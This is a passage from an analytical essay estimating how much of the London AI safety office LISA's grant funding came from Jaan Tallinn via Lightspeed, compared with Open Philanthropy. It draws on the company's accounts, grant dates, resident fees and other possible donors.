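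LISA's first accounts are better evidence. They cover the period from the company's formation in June 2023 to 30 June 2024, and Endole gives these figures from them:

| Item, 30 June 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total assets | £517,020 |
| of which cash | £25,770 |
| Liabilities | £213,990 |
| Net assets | £303,040 |
| Employees | 5 |

After a year, LISA had net assets of about £303,000. The company began with nothing and has no share capital, so this should equal all the income it had recorded minus all its costs. At the exchange rate LISA used in its appeal, $1.27 to the pound, the Lightspeed money and Open Philanthropy's first grant come to about £409,000. If LISA had no other grants, it had spent only about £106,000 of that, and fees had covered the rest of its costs, which included five employees, an office and two meals a day.

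That seems too little. If the £640,000 coworking grant is included, grants covered about £746,000 of LISA's costs, which is much more plausible for an organisation that expected its next office to cost at least £960,000 a year. So LISA had probably recorded at least part of the coworking grant by June 2024, unless its fees were unusually high or it had another large donor.

However, a company can record a grant before the money arrives. LISA's cash would have covered only about ten days of the basic plan. Its other £491,000 of assets could have included money Open Philanthropy still owed it, a deposit on the new office, or furniture, but Endole's summary doesn't break them down.

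The July 2024 grant came just after the period these accounts cover. The next accounts, which run to 30 June 2025, should include it and were due at Companies House by 31 March 2026. As of June 2026, the Charity Commission's record for LISA listed no accounts or trustees' report.

### Tallinn's share

Tallinn's share is $282,300 divided by the sum of that amount and Open Philanthropy's grants. It depends heavily on the end date and less on the coworking grant.

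| Period | Open Philanthropy's grants | Tallinn's share |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2023 | $237,000 | 54% |
| To July 2024 | $1,797,353 | 14% |
| To July 2024, without the coworking grant | $976,105 | 22% |
| To March 2025 | $3,444,358 | 8% |
| To March 2025, without the coworking grant | $2,623,110 | 10% |

These percentages assume that MATS London Ltd is LISA and that the funders paid in full. They leave out residents' fees and any unpublished gifts, so Tallinn's share of LISA's total income was lower. If LISA had collected a hypothetical additional $500,000 from those sources by March 2025, the 8% would fall to just under 7%. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative may also have kept a small percentage for handling the grant.

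If MATS London Ltd was a different company, the share is unknown but probably not zero, since LISA named Lightspeed among its first funders.

### Did Tallinn's money come first?

An 8% share could still have been decisive. A new office needs a building and staff before it can charge residents, and a large funder may take months to decide. A smaller grant that arrives first can let the office open on time and give the larger funder a working office to evaluate.

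The dates are consistent with this. Habryka expected Lightspeed to answer applicants by around the start of August 2023, but the programme ran slightly late. Nnadi, an applicant, quoted a 29 July email in which Lightspeed told more than 200 people that the full evaluation would finish in two to three weeks, or by about 19 August. LISA opened in September, and Open Philanthropy awarded its first grant in November. If Lightspeed kept to its revised schedule, LISA's founders knew about the $282,300 shortly before they opened and about three months before Open Philanthropy's award.

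Nobody has published the payment dates, though, and the money could have come too late to matter for the opening. It had to go through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to a company that was only two months old. The second tranche, about a third of the total, may have followed later. Open Philanthropy could also have privately told the founders to expect a grant well before November.

The founders may not have needed much money to open, either. The first office was in a building run by Techspace, which rents out serviced offices that usually require a shorter commitment than an ordinary lease. MATS already had staff in London. But a firm promise from Lightspeed could have been enough for the founders to sign a contract, even if the payment came weeks later.

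How much the early money mattered also depends on what Open Philanthropy would have done without it. The two grants total $519,300. If LISA needed that much for its first six months and Open Philanthropy would have covered any shortfall, then Lightspeed's grant mainly saved Open Philanthropy $282,300. But if Open Philanthropy would have given $237,000 regardless, then without Lightspeed's grant LISA would have lost more than half of its known grant funding for that period. Neither funder has explained how it took the other's grant into account.

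The early-money argument is therefore plausible but unproven, and it applies only to 2023. By the March 2025 grant, LISA had been open for 18 months and Open Philanthropy had supported it three times.

### Fees from residents

LISA's other known source of income is the fees it charges for space. In its announcement, LISA said it charged long-term residents "to cover our costs" but invited people who could not pay to get in touch anyway. It did not publish the rates, and Endole lists the company's turnover as unreported, so the total income from fees is unknown.

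LISA's Manifund appeal gave a basic budget of about $10,000 a year for each of 120 researchers, and a core budget of about $19,000. The difference, $1.06 million a year in total, was for subsidising individual researchers and new organisations, so LISA evidently didn't expect their fees to cover the full cost of their desks. Larger residents such as Apollo Research may have paid more, but LISA has not published what any of them paid.

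LISA still depended on donors in early 2025, despite the fees it charged. Its advertisement for a chief executive listed "widening the donor base and developing revenue streams" among the duties. Open Philanthropy accounts for 92% of the published grants up to March 2025. If Open Philanthropy had withdrawn, LISA would have had to replace most of that money or charge its residents much more.

Some of the fees probably came indirectly from the same donors. Open Philanthropy granted £230,010 ($288,732) to LASR Labs for its fellowship programme, which takes place at LISA. If LASR Labs spent £20,000 of this on desks there (again an invented figure), LISA would receive only that £20,000. The other £210,010 would go on things like stipends and supervisors.

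Even the £20,000 would be payment for desks and meals rather than a grant to LISA. Open Philanthropy chose to support LASR Labs, which could have rented space elsewhere. LISA can use a general support grant to hire staff or let a researcher in for free, whereas a fee may cover only the cost of hosting the person who pays it. If LISA charged LASR Labs less than cost, LISA's own grants would be helping to pay for the fellowship.

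For the same reason, Tallinn's grants to Apollo Research and MATS don't belong in his share of LISA's grants.

### Other possible donors

No other donor has published a grant to LISA large enough to change these shares much. In the Manifund appeal, LISA said it was seeking more money from Open Philanthropy and SFF, "amongst others". This makes it more likely that LISA applied unsuccessfully to SFF in 2024, although it may have decided not to apply once Open Philanthropy renewed its support.

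In its advertisement for a chief executive, LISA asked for experience of raising money from funders such as Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, the Foresight Institute and government schemes. LISA might seek money from these sources, but the list is not evidence that any of them had already funded it.

The March 2025 grant is the latest known from Open Philanthropy under either of its names. LISA has since agreed to take six floors at King's Cross, which will probably cost far more to run than the office these grants supported. It must either have found more money or expect its tenants to pay most of the cost. Any new grants would reduce Tallinn's share below 8%, unless he gave some of them himself.
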